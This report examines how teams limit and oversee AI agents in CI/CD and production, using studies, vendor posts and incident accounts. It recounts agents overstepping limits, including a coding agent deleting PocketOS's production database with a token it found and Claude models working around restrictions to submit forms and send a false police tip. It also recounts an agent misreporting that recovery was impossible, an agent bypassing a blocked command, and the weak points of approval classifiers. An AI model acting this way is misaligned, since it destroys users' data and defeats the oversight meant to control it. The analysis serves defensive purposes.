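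A researcher also couldn't check any of the payment contract's three stated rules from the agent's full commit history, because the agent follows or breaks them in a deployment system or a message.

Public repositories also leave out most commercial software, where teams may have stricter gates or none. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology company, showed that written instructions had not constrained what the agents did. The evidence came from transcripts of the agents' sessions and could not have come from commits alone.

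Even in public projects, researchers can study an agent's work only if they can recognize it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that settings can control how an agent is identified in commits. Voria and colleagues kept only commits with strong signs of an agent's authorship. This reduces mistakes about who wrote a commit, but it favors agents that work under their own accounts.

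### Changes to the pipeline itself

Repositories are much better evidence about changes to the pipeline, because most teams keep the pipeline's definition there. They show how often agents propose changes that need control-plane authority, and whether maintainers accept them.

AI agents' changes to CI/CD pipeline files are uncommon. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, these files account for 7,817 of 711,923 file changes, or about 1.1%. (The 3.25% in the paper's abstract covers all YAML files.) The changes appear in 2,383 pull requests, about 7% of the total. Maintainers merged 67.8% of these pull requests, compared with 71.8% of the rest. Builds succeeded at similar rates, 75.6% with pipeline changes and 74.9% without, and the paper concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. But a successful build is weak evidence of reliability here, because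 an agent can also make a build succeed by removing a failing check from the workflow.

Agents sometimes fail to update configuration when they should. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 214 agent pull requests that people revised during review, and 30 of them (14.0%) needed changes to the build configuration. The agents had often changed the application without updating project-wide settings to match.

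On one narrow measure, agents handle infrastructure about as well as people do. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests involving files that describe servers, networks and other resources for software to create. It matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository and period, and checked them for patterns it calls sustainability smells. Agents introduced a smell in 10.4% of pull requests and people in 10.3%. The most common smell was failing to keep the record of existing infrastructure in a shared location.

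### Application code and infrastructure in one change

A reviewer has more to judge when a pull request changes both an application and its deployment. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all in repositories with more than 100 stars. Most came from the AIDev dataset, and 5,144 came from MOSAIC-3M, where people wrote roughly half of the pull requests. Around 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure, and about three-quarters of those changed pipeline configuration.

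These combined changes also tend to be larger, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers paired each one with a pull request by the same agent that changed only application code. The two also had to match in the type of code they changed, the project's language group, whether they included tests, and roughly how many application files they changed. This produced 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M.

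In AIDev, the median time to merge was 16.60 hours for combined changes and 3.47 hours for the others. The difference between these medians is the 13.13 hours mentioned earlier, but the typical delay within a pair was much shorter. The median of those paired differences was 0.84 hours, or about 50 minutes, and in some pairs the combined change merged faster.

The ratio of 3.24 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for size, tests and the project's popularity. In a breakdown by type of file, pipeline configuration multiplied the time by 3.8 and files that set up infrastructure by 2.7, while container settings and automation scripts had no clear effect. In MOSAIC-3M, combined changes merged no more slowly, although a moderate delay could easily go undetected with only 80 pairs. The paper presents its estimates as causal, but matching removes only measured differences. If agents edit the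 pipeline mainly when a feature is difficult, the difficulty could explain part of the delay.

The medians also hide two very different routes to a merge. In AIDev, 43.1% of the matched combined changes merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, and in MOSAIC-3M the figure was 56.2%. These took a median of about half an hour. When someone else did step in, the median was 49.8 hours in AIDev and 15.6 hours in MOSAIC-3M. (The paper's abstract describes the 13.13 hours as a delay for reviewed changes, but the calculation covers all 687 pairs.)

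Maintainers reviewed people's work more often than agents' work. In MOSAIC-3M, 73.4% of the matched combined changes by people received a formal review, compared with 36.2% of those by agents. Maintainers using agents and merging the results themselves may explain only part of this gap, because a gap remained among contributors who had no permission to merge. In this group, across all kinds of change, 82.7% of people's pull requests received a review, compared with 63.6% of agents'.

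This gap may still overstate the lack of oversight. The data include only merged pull requests, so they leave out reviews in which a maintainer rejected an agent's change. Someone may also have read a change carefully before it was merged without comments. If the contributor has no permission to merge, the change must have been accepted by a maintainer or by automation that a maintainer set up.

### A review rule based on file paths

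Soualhi and Suleiman are particularly concerned about unreviewed changes to workflow files. If a pull request alters the workflow that tests it, a passing result is no longer independent evidence that the change works. They propose protecting sensitive directories, such as those for workflows and infrastructure, with a CODEOWNERS file, which assigns reviewers to file paths. Teams would also turn off automatic merging for pull requests that touch these directories and require approval from at least one person other than the author. Pull requests that change only application code could merge as quickly as before.

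This is the same kind of approval gate as R05 in the payment contract. If the required reviewer is a person, it would also prevent another agent's edit to a workflow from being merged on Copilot's approval alone. Soualhi and Suleiman did not test the rule. Many workflows run a script stored elsewhere in the repository, so an agent could weaken a check by editing the script without touching a protected directory. The protected paths should therefore include every script that the workflow runs.

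### Limits on agents that run inside the pipeline

Workflow files also record some of the limits that teams place on agents. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 197,000 active repositories for workflows that run or configure a coding agent. They found that 6,345 repositories had contained such workflows at some point, and that 9,265 of these workflows were still in place in October 2026. Most of these were for reviewing pull requests or sorting issues, and only 5.7% were for writing code.

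Of the workflows in which a new issue or comment can start the agent, 85% restrict who can do so, but only 19% specify the permissions of the agent's access token. The workflows that don't specify them use the repository's default permissions, which may be narrow or broad. One type of trigger is riskier because it can expose a repository's secrets when an outsider opens a pull request. Only 55% of the 327 agent workflows that use this trigger restrict who can activate it.

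These restrictions are enforced, but Ogenrwot and colleagues read only what the files declare and did not observe any runs. A workflow that declares no restriction may still be restricted by an organization's settings, which don't appear in the repository.

An estimated 20% of repositories lose all their detected agent workflows within three months, and 44% within a year. The dataset does not record why, and a team that moves its agent to a shared workflow in another repository looks the same as one that has stopped using it.

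## What teams running these agents report

Repositories record the changes an agent proposes but very little of what it does in a live system. The main public sources on live behavior are blog posts and documentation from the teams that run or sell these agents. These are good evidence of what the teams have configured but weaker evidence that the configuration works, because each team chooses which incidents to describe and rarely has a comparable set of incidents that people handled without an agent.

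### The Kiro team's triage agent

Kiro is a coding agent from AWS. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers uses it to investigate alarms. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with its evidence and a recommended next step. It had ruled out everything except a software bug and a capacity problem. The on-call engineer then chose what to do by typing one sentence. The team runs about 250 of these investigations a month, and they take a median of 13.6 minutes.

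The firmest limit on the agent is its credentials, which let it read from AWS accounts but not change them. Somarouthu also reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads. This is less reassuring than the credentials, because about six calls in a 200-call investigation would do something other than read, and one bad write can cause an outage. Reads carry some risk too, since an agent could find a password in a log and copy it into a ticket.

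The agent investigates according to written rules. It starts with an index of 107 playbooks and opens only the one that matches the alarm because, in Somarouthu's experience, putting every playbook in the prompt stops working at about ten. For ambiguous cases, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Agreement deserves less weight because models from different vendors often failed together in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues.

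The agent can change its own instructions more freely than it can change production. When an engineer corrects it, the system stores the correction and loads it into every later session, and the agent edits the document that misled it. It also drafts new playbooks, which engineers review. Somarouthu admits that the pipeline for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was waiting in it. Read-only credentials can't prevent this kind of fault, and at 250 investigations a month, a bad lesson could affect many of them before anyone traced it. A team with a similar agent should review changes to the agent's memory as carefully as it reviews code changes.

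Somarouthu counts hundreds of corrections and thousands of completed runs, but the ratio of the two is not an error rate. One correction can stop a mistake that the agent had made many times, and a wrong diagnosis that nobody noticed produces no correction.

### Where other teams stop the agent

Anthropic's continuous integration team has a similar arrangement. According to the company's *Claude on call*, the team's agent posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. When it has a fix, it usually submits a pull request for the on-call engineer to review. It also decides which alerts can wait until morning. Even an agent without write access can do harm here, because a fault it wrongly leaves until morning continues all night.

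A second Anthropic agent does act on live traffic, widening or reversing canary releases by adjusting feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. It has the permissions of the engineer who built it, so it can change whatever that engineer can unless the flag system adds its own limits.

Several companies let the agent work largely on its own until the merge. LaunchDarkly, which sells feature-flag software, has three agents that go from an alert to an open pull request without routine human involvement. The recruiting-software company Metaview gives its agent read-only access to a copy of the database and lets it propose fixes. Metaview's *How we cut engineering triage time by 80% with AI-Powered observability* reports that many bugs need almost no human work beyond clicking "merge". AWS has published a recipe in which its DevOps Agent writes a repair plan and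 Kiro carries it out unattended on a separate branch, with file edits and shell commands approved in advance. In another AWS example, Kiro opens a pull request, and nothing reaches production until a reviewer merges it.

A separate branch keeps the new code away from production, but shell commands can still reach any system that the job's network and credentials allow. A team that copies the AWS recipe should check that access first.

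Krafton, the publisher of the game PUBG, uses agents only to assist the people responding to incidents. Its engineer Junghun Kim said in June that this is because AI still makes wrong judgments during incidents and some actions are too hard to roll back. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds Claude extremely good at searching logs but still prone to mistaking correlation for cause.

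Krafton's results also show why it is hard to credit an agent with faster repairs. Metaview attributes an 80% cut in triage time to its agent. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Krafton's average repair time fell 81%, from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, but Kim credits the company's response process, "not some sort of AI magic". Both companies changed several things at once, including how their engineers access logs and other records. Neither figure isolates the agent's contribution, because that would require a comparison with similar incidents handled with the same tools but no agent.

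### What the products allow by default

Most teams start from a product's default settings, and these differ widely:

| Product | What the agent may do by default | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Read files in the workspace and run read-only git commands | A person must approve everything else |
| Claude Code on individual and Team plans | Take any action that an automated classifier allows | The classifier blocks risky actions, and repeated blocks bring back manual approval |
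| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Open a pull request | A person must approve the test workflows before they run |
| Azure SRE Agent, in incident response plans | Act on an incident without approval | The product rejects delete commands, and the agent's identity has only the access its owner granted |

In Kiro, users can turn any answer to a prompt into a permanent rule, and a rule that denies an action always overrides one that allows it. Matching rules to commands is the hard part, because a harmless-looking command can start a second program. Kiro therefore asks for approval when an option of the archiving tool tar would start another program, even if the user has already trusted tar. If Kiro can't parse a command well enough to check it, current versions block it in most cases and tell the agent to rewrite it. This spares people from approving commands that the software could not interpret.

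Claude Code used to ask before every command or file change, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier is an enforced limit, but it judges each action and can get it wrong. Its rule against sending secrets elsewhere is firmer, and a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

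Default settings are also a poor guide to the settings people use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many users had also written rules that let Python run without approval. Such a rule permits nearly everything. CodeScribe's agent, for example, used Python to do a job that had been blocked. Auto mode ignores these rules.

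None of this helps much when an agent runs unattended, as the Kiro team's does, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. The limits then have to come from credentials and from rules that software can enforce without a person.

### What AWS and Microsoft recommend

Microsoft and AWS give different guidance on whether a person should decide to roll back. Microsoft's *DevOps Playbook for the Agentic Era* (2026) leaves that decision to people and lets agents in production carry out only pre-approved fixes. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends alarms that automatically trigger a rollback when quality crosses a threshold. The two do not directly contradict each other, because the AWS advice covers releasing new versions of an agent and Microsoft's covers software that agents help to run.

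Automatic rollback is better for a failing canary. On the first night of the payment example, three payments a minute were failing, so waiting 15 minutes for an engineer would have meant about 45 more failures. If a rollback could lose data, a person should probably make the decision.

AWS also recommends that the pipeline test how an agent behaves and block a new version that completes too few tasks, chooses the wrong tools or invents too many answers. It advises setting the thresholds at the agent's current level and tightening them later. This is practical, but a poor agent will start with low thresholds. AWS also recommends triggering a rollback on purpose, so that the team learns whether it works before an incident.

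Microsoft focuses more on what an agent may submit. It recommends blocking agents' commits to sensitive files, requiring human approval for new software packages outside an approved list, and making every action traceable to the person who authorized it. It also warns against trusting tests that an agent wrote for its own code. One remedy is mutation testing, which inserts small faults into the code to check whether the tests fail. If someone reversed the sign in a shipping calculation and every test still passed, the tests could not be relied on to block faulty code.

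Microsoft also suggests tracking how many agent pull requests people merge without changes, a measure with the same weakness as the override rate.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers who believed they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

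The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also got worse over the session, stopping about 17% of commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's figures also show that a person would add little to the classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The result was similar for pairs of agents, where a second check added much less than its own success rate would suggest.

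Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product that includes the classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs, and had little to lose. An engineer with access to a real payments database would probably be more careful. But the drop from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes, which were the same throughout. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

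Anthropic's data from real use are less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the sample covers only accounts that had agreed to share data.

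People reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, but a plan also gives the reader much more to judge than a command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

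That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. Some reports fall into both groups. The study cannot give a failure rate because people don't file reports when a review works.

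Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. That advice can be sound despite the 13.6% result if such reviews are rare and the reviewer sees the whole plan, but the testers' experiment did not cover that case.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Some of them may now watch the work as it happens instead of approving it in advance. That can work for editing code, but not for an action that takes effect at once.

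Code review seems to change too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. They divided each person's reviews into tenths, in order:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
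| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median time before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers fall into habits as their workload grows, and pull requests wait longer and then get less attention.

Better agents could produce much the same pattern. All the main agents were updated during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They treat the fall in comments as evidence of less effort, but reviewers also comment less when they find fewer faults. Approval of people's pull requests fell over the same months, which counts against a general rise in leniency but is just as consistent with improving agents. Reviewers' experience predicted the pattern better than the passage of time did, but the two are hard to separate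 because each reviewer gains experience as the months pass. Reviewers were also far from approving everything. Even in the last tenth, about half the reviews neither approved the change nor requested a revision.

The testers' experiment is stronger evidence that attention declines, because the right answer was known. It also suggests that sending a person fewer requests could be safer than sending them all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches that conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires. For a rough calculation with Anthropic's figures, suppose a filter misses half the dangerous requests but forwards so few requests overall that the reviewer still stops 17% of the dangerous ones they see, the early rate. The reviewer would then stop 0.5 × 17%, or 8.5%, of all dangerous requests. Without the filter, a reviewer who had already answered more than 50 prompts would stop 5%. Both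 figures are far too low for a payment service, so a team should use the filter to block requests as well as to select them.

Developers report a similar gap between what they believe and what they do. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* describes a January 2026 survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource. In it, 96% did not trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a tool that scans code for faults, so it benefits from this finding. The two answers can be consistent, since a developer may leave the checking to the test suite or to a colleague, though relying on a colleague works only if the colleague reviews the code. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after an outage in December 2025, which suggests that some of its engineers had been working without it.

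### Approvals that no person gave

Approval rates can also include approvals that no person gave. *Who Approved This?* describes Bashi AI, a London startup that was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each merge. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into its main branch, excluding routine bot updates, met that rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account.

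GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead. Its log contains the account, the version of the code, the verdict and the time, but not who made the decision, and transcripts of the agents' sessions did not settle that either. Sometimes the lead had decided and the agent passed the decision on, and sometimes the lead had left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which had happened.

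Bashi AI chose this arrangement deliberately and published it voluntarily, so other companies may well have the same gap without knowing it. An auditor who counted approvals there would have found full compliance. A team can avoid this gap by giving each agent its own account and not counting that account toward the required approvals. The payment contract gives the agent its own identity in R07, but a careless engineer could still leave a personal login where the agent can use it.

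A team could check whether its reviewers are reading the changes they review by copying the testers' experiment. It would occasionally show a reviewer a change with a known fault, in a system that cannot merge it, and count how often the reviewer objects. With 50 such changes a year, the team could roughly estimate the share of faults its reviewers catch, which approval and override rates don't measure.

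### Relying less on review

Datadog reports that automated checks replaced code review as the main way to ensure correct code in two of its projects. One is a streaming engine that passed millions of simulated runs. The same starting conditions always give the same result, so engineers can replay any failure. The other, a rewrite of the database Redis, had reached a staging system that resembled production. These projects suit the method because the correct behavior of a database is unusually easy to specify, while a checkout page has many more unwritten rules.

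Rootly, which sells incident-management software, relies on reversing faulty releases quickly. It releases customer-facing changes gradually and rolls them back automatically if they use up the error budget too quickly. The company argues that nobody can read every pull request thoroughly any more, so engineers should spend their time on catching faults soon after release. It says it is too early to claim that the approach works. The approach should suit faults that make requests fail, but not faults such as a wrong shipping charge, which don't affect the error budget.

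## Incident reports: which limit was missing or failed

A rollback restores the previous version of a program, but it can't bring back data that an agent has deleted. PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms, had this problem on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted its production database. The accounts conflict in places and come mostly from companies that share the blame, but together they show fairly precisely which limits were missing.

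### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

The founder, Jer Crane, posted his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.

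To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single web request to delete the volume, which held the production data. Nine seconds later, the data and the backups Railway kept with it were gone.

Crane writes that he had configured the agent with explicit safety rules, and he quotes one about destructive actions in two forms. The short form, which he attributes to Cursor, is "don't run destructive operations", and it would cover the deletion. The longer form, from the agent's own later message, forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the data with a web request to a hosting company, not with git, the tool that records versions of code. The longer form therefore didn't literally cover the deletion, though its purpose obviously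 did. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which is so broad that it gives an agent very little to check. Crane's short form may only be a paraphrase, so the published evidence doesn't show whether the agent broke an explicit ban on deleting data or whether the ban applied only to git.

Whichever wording applied, the token allowed the deletion. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that customers use, but it gave access to everything in the account. He describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token can be narrowed to a single environment such as staging. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't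 make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

However, a narrower token might not have saved the database, because the tokens he describes are limited by place, not by type of action. (Railway does offer granular permissions, but for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.) Custom domains usually point to the live service, so a token for managing them would need production access and could presumably still delete a production volume. Crane was probably too harsh about Railway's system, but he was right to ask for tokens limited to particular operations.

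Giving the agent its own short-lived identity, as R07 does in the payment contract, would not have been enough either, because this agent used a credential it was never meant to have. A team also has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach, or block its environment from contacting the hosting company. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, criticized PocketOS for leaving such a token in its files. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but by both companies' accounts the agent found the token without anyone granting it.

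| Limit | On 24 April | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about destructive actions | Quoted in two forms, one limited to git commands | Neither company describes a change |
| Access to the token | In a file the agent could read | Railway recommends a connection that leaves no token on disk |
| Scope of the token | The whole account | Railway is reviewing how it presents the choice |
| Deletion through the API | Immediate | Users can undo it for 48 hours |
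| Backups kept with the volume | Disappeared with it | Railway delays their deletion too |

Railway's dashboard already had the 48-hour delay. Someone who deleted a volume there could change their mind during that time, but a program that sent the same instruction through the API got no delay, because Railway had attached the limit to the dashboard rather than to the deletion itself. Unlike CodeScribe's agent, which had to find a way around a blocked command, the PocketOS agent met no block and sent the same kind of request that deployment scripts send every day.

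Abdelwahab writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That seems right for this request, although an agent with the same token could still take a service down until someone restored the volume. It doesn't hold for other ways of destroying data. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables from inside a running database asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply called it a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguards had applied to the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with the database password could do the same damage.

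### How much data PocketOS lost

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had restored its newest usable backup, which was three months old. He had spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. That Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

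PocketOS got its data back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Cooper got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed this, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". Since the two companies disagree about much else, their agreement here is good evidence that little or nothing was permanently lost. PocketOS probably still had to merge the bookings taken over the weekend with the recovered database.

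The restoration took half an hour, but it began about two days after the deletion. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, yet for more than 30 hours it couldn't tell its customer whether recovery was possible. One reason may be that the old deletion route made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. Crane asks hosting companies to publish a service level for recovery, and this delay is a good reason to do so. A team can also measure recovery time by deleting a test volume and timing how long the provider takes to restore it.

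### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had acted. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not verified this, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as a confession, with the agent "on the record, in writing".

The message is better treated as text that a model generated when an angry user asked it to explain the deletion. The model had the earlier conversation in its context and could generate a plausible account from it, whether or not that account matched what had produced the request. The message even counts the deletion as a violation of the rule about git commands, which suggests that it repeats the accusation more than it reports a cause. Anthropic has given a similar warning about other incidents, stressing that a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide to its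 motives, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

The request that reached Railway and the location of the token are much better evidence than the agent's confession, because they don't depend on what the agent wrote later. An engineer working from that evidence would remove the token, instead of responding to the confession by adding another line to the prompt about not guessing.

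An agent's account can also be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing enforced it. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive then announced that the product would separate development and production databases automatically instead of relying on an instruction.

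### AWS Cost Explorer: an agent with an engineer's permissions

Both companies in the PocketOS case published technical details. The public record of an AWS outage in December 2025 consists of a denial and a newspaper report based on unnamed sources.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the February *Financial Times* report. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let the coding tool Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions. Kiro could make the change without a second person's approval, which such changes would normally need.

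Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its duration or say what Kiro did, so the 13-hour figure and the account of the deletion come only from the newspaper's sources.

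The two sides agree that the engineer's role had too many permissions, which is the most important point for an agent contract. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". But if an agent inherits an engineer's role, any mistake in that role's permissions also applies to the agent. A role without permission to delete that environment would have prevented the outage, whether a person or an agent proposed the deletion.

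Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The permissions would have allowed that, but neither account includes enough detail to judge whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete the environment. For example, they don't describe what was wrong with the system or what else Kiro could have tried.

It is also unclear what happened to the approval prompt. Kiro asks before acting by default, so the engineer must have turned the prompts off, allowed this kind of command earlier, or approved the deletion itself. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, which makes it less likely that anyone approved the specific command. AWS could make prompts compulsory for production if someone had switched them off, but a second prompt would probably achieve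 little if someone had read the first and approved it, given that Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

AWS chose to require peer review for production access and to train its staff. These measures are consistent with the claim of user error, since a company has every reason to guard against it, although The Decoder thinks they conflict with that claim. The Stack makes the more useful objection that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by an agent. A colleague who agrees that an engineer needs production access has not reviewed what the engineer's agent later does with it. The peer might not even be a person, since at Bashi AI a coding agent gave the only approval for 27% of merges.

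The *Financial Times* also reported an outage involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and in a later post it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon gives enough detail to tell which limit failed.

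### A check that the user removed

The engineer Alexey Grigorev has been unusually open about his part in a similar accident. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could no longer distinguish live resources from those that were safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it erased the site's network, its services and a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support.

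He later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent. By letting it both make and execute the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. Claude Code could have asked him first, but he might not have noticed the problem, because the plan was based on the same wrong information about what was live. A lock on the production database that the agent had no permission to lift would not have depended on that information.

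### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

The PocketOS incident began when the agent hit an obstacle in a routine task and looked for a way around it. Anthropic has found the same pattern in its own testing. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and servers, including submitting sensitive forms and reaching data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

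Anthropic calls most of these behaviors "persistence". The company, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), says Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. Similarly, in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents hardly ever followed a rule that required them to give up the task. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model was supposed to stop before submitting a form on a government website but submitted it anyway.

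In the best-known case, a Claude model was supposed to devise and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. This safeguard belonged to the police, and Anthropic could not have counted on it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A deployment team that logs every action but reads the logs only during an occasional review could take just as long to discover a mistake.

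Anthropic has since changed both the model's training and the environment around it. The new training is meant to make such workarounds less likely and may help everywhere, but it can't rule them out in a particular run. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these behaviors. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Anthropic reports that its new tools blocked every case it described. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the tools will have to catch workarounds nobody has seen yet.

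Cutting off the internet is the firmest of these measures because it doesn't depend on recognizing a bad action. A deployment agent can't work offline, since it has to reach the systems it deploys to, but its team can get part of the benefit by allowing connections only to a short list of addresses. If PocketOS had left Railway's API off such a list for staging tasks, the agent couldn't have used the token.

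### How often it happens

None of these incident reports gives a failure rate. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, and the review is still going on. Crane doesn't say how many tasks his agent had completed safely before April, and Amazon gives no figure for Kiro.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four comparatively serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that the scan had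 missed. It then searched far more widely and found no others as severe.

| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access, first scan | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Flagged for closer review in the wider search | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All those in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

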